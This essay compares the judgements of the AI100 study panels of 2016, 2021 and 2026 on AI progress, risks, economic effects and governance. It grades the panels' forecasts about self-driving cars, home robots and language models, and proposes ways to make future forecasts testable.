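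The record supports the sceptics. The Geneva talks led to no second round, and the September summit produced a promise to keep talking. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) cites analysts who think the AI channel may be the meeting's most important result, but the only other results were a short truce and a coal purchase. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) takes a middle position, and its full headline adds that readers shouldn't count the two leaders out either.

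The optimists are more convincing when they argue that the two countries can cooperate on accidents and criminal use, but the sceptics have the better case when they doubt an agreement to limit AI capabilities. A channel for sharing information about incidents requires little of either country, and each can stop using it if the other abuses it. With a limit on training, a government could lose its lead and would find out too late if the other side had cheated. A serious accident could change that by making both governments fear losing control of AI more than falling behind.

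The panel probably took little account of the September talks in reaching its pessimistic view. It did most of its drafting in early 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing, and Kommersant's summary mentions neither the visit nor the Washington summit. The panel could have added something during the rounds of comments that followed, since the report came out more than six weeks after the summit. The talks weaken any claim that the two countries were making no effort to cooperate. They offer little evidence on the panel's other doubt, whether leading countries would keep to an agreement, because Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed on a limit that either could break.

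## How did AI100's judgements change between 2016, 2021 and 2026?

AI100's panels have become more impressed by AI and more worried about it, but their view of its economic effect has hardly changed. The 2021 panel found no large effect on the economy, and the 2026 panel reached a similar conclusion after far more spending. The 2016 panel was too optimistic about self-driving cars, while the 2021 panel underestimated language models.

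### What each panel had to do

Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the 17-member panel that wrote AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). The Standing Committee chose to ask how AI would change life in a typical North American city by 2030, after considering a survey of AI's branches or a study of a single technology. The panel picked eight areas, including transport, health care and employment, and looked 15 years back and 15 years ahead in each. Its brief excluded military uses. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018) explained that the panel and the committee wanted to start conversations about how society might shape and share AI, as well as to make accurate forecasts.

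*Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) introduced AI100's standing questions. Horvitz, AI100's founder, had remarked that it takes at least two points to define a line, and the committee wanted questions that later panels could answer again. Michael Littman of Brown University chaired the 2021 panel, which also had 17 members and never met in person because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its study covered the whole world and answered the 12 standing questions plus two from earlier workshops, on AI that predicts people's behaviour and AI that helps care for them.

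Answers from 2021 and 2026 are therefore directly comparable, while the 2016 report has to be matched by subject. The 2021 panel did some of that matching by adding notes to the 2016 text. Julie Shah, a roboticist at MIT and the only person on both the 2016 and 2021 panels, led the work. Toby Walsh served on both the 2021 and 2026 panels.

### Five judgements side by side

The quotations in the last column come from Smith's list of takeaways and Constantin's article.

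| | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief advances | Deep learning, above all in computer vision | Language models and generated images; AI had moved "into the real world" | Scaling, generative AI and reasoning models |
| Progress towards general AI | No "general purpose" AI existed | "Still far from producing fully general AI systems" | "General purpose AI tools" were in everyday use |
| Most pressing dangers | Bias, loss of privacy and misuse; "no cause for concern" about an imminent threat to humankind | "Techno-solutionism", biased decisions and disinformation | Cyberattacks, military AI, faked recordings and risks "once seen as pure science fiction" |
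| Economy and jobs | AI would mostly replace "tasks rather than jobs" at first | No "large aggregate economic effects" | AI "is not yet paying its way" |
| Governance | Governments needed expertise; the wrong regulation would be "a tragic mistake" | Governments were "still behind the curve" | "Fragmented", with little consensus among states |

The change in the second row is partly a change of meaning. When the 2016 panel wrote, developers built each AI system for one job, which took "years of focused research". Wooldridge used "general purpose" to mean that the same model can now write software and plan a holiday, not that AI can do everything a person can.

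The 2021 panel thought AI would probably remain very far from human abilities unless developers tied it more closely to the physical world. This was wrong about mathematics, though it may still be right about physical work such as plumbing. The panel listed mathematical discovery among AI's unsolved grand challenges, and defined it as coming up with an interesting new conjecture and proving it in a way people understand. The AI proofs of October and November 2026 met the second half of that definition, which looks like the harder half, but people had proposed both conjectures long before.

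The 2016 panel was at least as worried about fear of AI as about AI itself. It warned that suspicion could slow development or drive it underground, and make safety research harder. It also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not "even possible", which looks rash now. Its statement that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind has held up better, because the break-ins by AI models came a decade later and were nowhere near such a threat.

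By 2021 the harms were no longer hypothetical, and the panel pointed to governments and companies invading people's privacy and to biased systems that people trusted because a computer seemed neutral. It used the term "techno-solutionism" for treating AI as a cure for everything when it is only a tool. In a note on a prediction that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete, the panel said some passages from 2016 could be read as techno-solutionist.

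The list of dangers grew partly because of the panels' instructions. The 2016 panel said nothing about AI in war because the committee had excluded the topic, so the panel's silence is not evidence that its members thought military AI was harmless.

The 2026 panel was more pessimistic about governance than the 2021 panel, even though governments had done more by then. This was presumably because AI had advanced faster still. In 2021 more than 60 countries had national AI initiatives, but few had passed laws specifically about AI, and only Belgium had legislated on lethal autonomous weapons. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and the safety summits all came later. The 2026 panel also raised national security, but the 2021 panel had already recorded in its notes that governments saw an "AI race" in those terms.

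### Had the 2021 panel already found no economic effect?

AI100's 2021 panel wrote that AI "has not been responsible for large aggregate economic effects", and suggested this might be because it had so far affected only narrow parts of the economy. The panel said globalisation, the business cycle and the pandemic had mattered much more. In a note on the 2016 report, it added that large-scale disruption would probably take many years, "if it happens at all".

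The same finding is more troubling in 2026. The five big technology companies will probably spend more than eight times as much on lasting assets this year as they did in 2020. A small investment is unlikely to affect the national figures, but investors need a very large one to pay off somewhere. The 2021 panel's explanation is also weaker now that so many people use AI, although most companies still use it lightly.

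Two panels reaching the same conclusion is not twice the evidence, since neither could have seen a small gain in such noisy national figures.

Earlier panels had more economic expertise. Erik Brynjolfsson, who now argues that AI's gains have become visible, was on the 2016 panel. The 2021 panel included Guy Berger, then principal economist at LinkedIn, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor with a doctorate in economics.

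The panels' warnings about jobs have held up unevenly. The 2016 panel named taxi and truck drivers as likely to be replaced, but AI seems to have affected young programmers and office workers first. The 2021 panel's warning has proved more accurate. It said companies might use AI simply to shift income towards their owners, which could increase inequality without raising productivity, though it saw no sign of this at the time. Hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI has since fallen while productivity has stayed flat. This is the kind of pattern the panel told readers to watch for, although how much AI contributed to it is still disputed.

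### Three panels on the limits of deep learning

All three panels thought the leading method of their day was nearing its limits. The 2016 panel expected older forms of AI to re-emerge as researchers recognised the "inevitable limitations" of relying on deep learning alone. The 2021 panel said general methods were running short of computing power and data, and that the dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end". Deep learning became more dominant after both reports.

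That record is a reason to discount the 2026 panel's warning that developers are short of the data and compute they need for scaling, but not to ignore it, because the new warning is more specific. The stock of public text is finite, and researchers can estimate roughly when developers will use it up. The 2026 panel also expects progress to come from reasoning models, which are a product of deep learning, rather than from a return to older methods.

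The older methods did come back in one respect. The 2016 panel listed theorem proving among the techniques that researchers were neglecting. Ten years later, people could trust an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture partly because Lean, a descendant of that tradition, had checked each step. Combining a neural network with older logical methods worked well, and this is close to the 2021 panel's advice to combine general and specialised methods.

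### How the 2016 forecasts have done so far

The 2016 panel's horizon is 2030, so none of its forecasts has run its full course.

**Self-driving cars.** AI100's 2016 panel wrote that autonomous transport "will soon be commonplace", and cited an outside prediction of wide adoption by 2020. It expected city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work. The panel was impressed by how fast the field had moved since 2004, when no team finished a US government race for driverless vehicles in the desert. By 2016 Google's cars had driven 1.5 million miles, mostly on ordinary streets.

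American drivers cause roughly one death for every 85 million miles, and Google's cars had covered less than 2% of that distance. That was too little driving to tell whether they were much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

The 2021 panel said the optimistic predictions had "failed to materialize", because driving demands exceptional safety in complicated places. Driverless cars then worked in only a few locations, such as Phoenix, where the weather is good. By the end of 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, had about 2,500 driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas. The technology works, but these taxis are a tiny fraction of the nearly 300 million vehicles in the United States, and the new kind of city that the panel described has not appeared.

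**Home robots.** The same panel was much more careful about home robots, and more accurate. It noted that robot vacuum cleaners had sold in the millions, while hopes for other home robots had largely gone unmet. It expected high costs and unreliable hardware to limit robots to narrow jobs. It gave only one date, guessing that research on robot arms might become useful in homes around 2025. That was a little early, since the most impressive robot results of November 2026 came from a factory and a simulation.

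The panel probably judged robots better because it could learn from a long history of disappointment with them. One member, Rodney Brooks, had co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

The 2016 panel wrote that AI "could" improve the health of millions of people, but only if doctors and patients trusted it and regulatory and commercial obstacles were removed. Almost any outcome would be consistent with that forecast, though its direction was right. In 2021 the panel reported that software could detect some cancers and eye diseases, but few hospitals used it. In a later randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, as Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

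### What the 2021 panel said about language models

The 2021 report described the main ingredients of ChatGPT 14 months before it came out. The panel called the transformer the "go-to approach" for language, noted that models such as GPT-3 could write news stories, poems and computer code, and said that "interactive chat technologies have great potential".

It then played down what such models could do, saying that they did "not exhibit deep understanding" of what they read and that their high scores on question-answering tests came partly from exploiting accidental patterns in the tests. Using them well meant "finding scenarios where their incomplete mastery still provides value". Many companies that have tried to profit from chatbots would recognise that description. But the report gave readers no reason to expect that chatbots would become a mass-market product within two years.

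The 2016 panel had made a related mistake. It wrote that AI does not deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue" but improves step by step. This was a fair account of the research, since ChatGPT was a modest technical advance on existing models, but not of how the public would experience it.

### Why insiders missed it

Rahwan told hpd that the 2021 panel had been very positive about AI's potential to develop quickly, but had failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment". This gives the panel too much credit, since it thought deep learning's dominance might be ending. He attributes the error partly to the surprising power of scaling, which brought progress without the usual wait for new ideas.

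His explanation is puzzling, because steady progress from known methods ought to be easier to predict than a conceptual breakthrough. The evidence was also public. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020 by a group that included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both now at Anthropic, showed that prediction error fell smoothly as models, data and compute grew. But those laws predict only a model's error. A reader in 2021 could have used them to work out how much better a model 100 times larger would be at guessing the next word, but not whether it could pass a law exam or whether anyone would want to talk to it.

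In a talk at Stanford on 18 November, Wooldridge asked why "the field's own insiders" had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go, according to Stanford HAI. Being an insider may have been a handicap on this question, although AI100 presents its insiders as an advantage and the preface to the 2021 report promises an "insider's" perspective. Academics build careers on new ideas, so they would naturally doubt that a much larger budget could replace new ideas. Few universities could afford to test scaling themselves. AI researchers in 2021 had also just watched the predictions about self-driving cars fail.

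Each panel may have corrected for the last surprise. The 2016 panel had seen self-driving cars improve faster than expected and predicted more of the same. By 2021 the cars had disappointed, and that year's panel was cautious about language models. The 2026 panel, having seen language models exceed expectations, tells readers to prepare for more surprises. Two errors are too few to establish a pattern, but if there is one, the 2026 panel is more likely to have expected too much than too little.

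### Did other forecasters do better?

Most forecasters have underestimated AI recently. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

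Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July, and the companies' own third-quarter figures put the total at $108 billion, so the forecast was too low on either count. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he also underestimated AI progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

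These results count somewhat in AI100's favour, because people who knew the field made better predictions than people who were only good at forecasting. But AI sped up during this period, so the most optimistic people were bound to look good. If someone had scored predictions about driverless cars between 2016 and 2021, company leaders would probably have come last.

AI100's panels can't be given a percentage score because they seldom attached dates or amounts to their expectations. The State of AI Report, which is written by investors, does so every year. It has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half marks for the partial hits. The investors grade their own forecasts, and easy predictions would score higher than bold ones, but readers can see exactly where they went wrong.

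### What the 2026 panel expects by 2031

The 2026 panel's forecasts are mostly as loose as its predecessors'. The right-hand column suggests how the next panel could test them.

| The panel's expectation | A possible test in 2031 |
|---|---|
| Progress will rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason | Has the compute used to train the best models grown much more slowly than it did before 2026? |
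| Other fields that think themselves immune to AI will soon change | Has AI taken over much of the work in a field whose members ruled that out in 2026? |
| Plumbing and domestic electrical work will stay beyond AI | Can a householder hire a robot to do an ordinary repair? |
| International rules will work only if the United States and China cooperate | Have rules without one of them changed how companies build frontier models? |
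| If the pace lasts, the next five years will be just as surprising | None, unless someone records now what people expect |

The last expectation, which Smith lists as the panel's final takeaway, is almost impossible to refute. It applies only if AI doesn't slow down, and in that case something will surprise somebody. The panel also declines to say whether progress will continue or flatten, and it gives no date by which AI should have begun to pay its way. The State of AI Report states, "A forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." The panel's caution is understandable after the record of 2016 and 2021, but it leaves the next panel with little to assess.

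The committee could easily fix this by now asking each member of the 2026 panel for probabilities, such as the probability that US labour productivity will grow by more than 2.5% a year between 2026 and 2031. Twelve such answers would show how much the members disagree, which is hard to see in the report because they all had to endorse its text.

### "Out of date by the time you read it"

The panel's warning about its own report was correct for only some of the contents. The technical judgements became outdated fastest, and those on pretraining and cyberattacks were already outdated when the report was published.

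The finding about the wider economy held up much better, because companies take years to reorganise and governments take years to negotiate, while a developer can release a better model every few months. The report is therefore more reliable on institutions than on what AI can do, even though the panel's expertise is mainly in the latter.

Readers can't learn any of this from a blanket warning. The panel would have helped them more by dating each finding and saying which ones it expected to become outdated first.

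### Is five years too long?

The UN's scientific panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for five years, the length would grow between 380-fold and 33,000-fold. An agent that could do an hour's work when one AI100 report came out could then do between ten weeks' and 18 years' work by the next. No single report could help readers plan for both extremes. Because the 2021 report came out before ChatGPT, no full AI100 panel assessed ChatGPT until almost four years after its release.

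Other publications now cover the years between AI100 reports. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), for example, is the ninth in a yearly series, so a policymaker who wants to know what AI can do this year has no reason to wait for AI100.

The best argument for keeping AI100's five-year schedule is that yearly reports already exist, so AI100 can judge the slow changes that they judge badly. A yearly deadline also treats a forecast as wrong when it is merely early. The 2023 State of AI Report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. The next year's report had to mark this as a miss, but it later came true and would have counted as a success over five years.

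A long gap between reports also makes it easier to admit mistakes, because people who publish every year have last year's position to defend. Only one of the 2021 panel's 17 members had helped to make the earlier predictions about self-driving cars, so the panel could say plainly that those predictions had failed.

AI100's five-year cycle suits a historical record much better than it suits advice. Five years is a short interval for a study meant to last a century. Repeating the study has made its economic finding more informative. In 2021 the panel could say only that AI had not yet had a large economic effect, while the 2026 panel could say that this was still true after five more years and an enormous investment. If the 2031 panel reaches the same conclusion, "not yet" will be much harder to defend.
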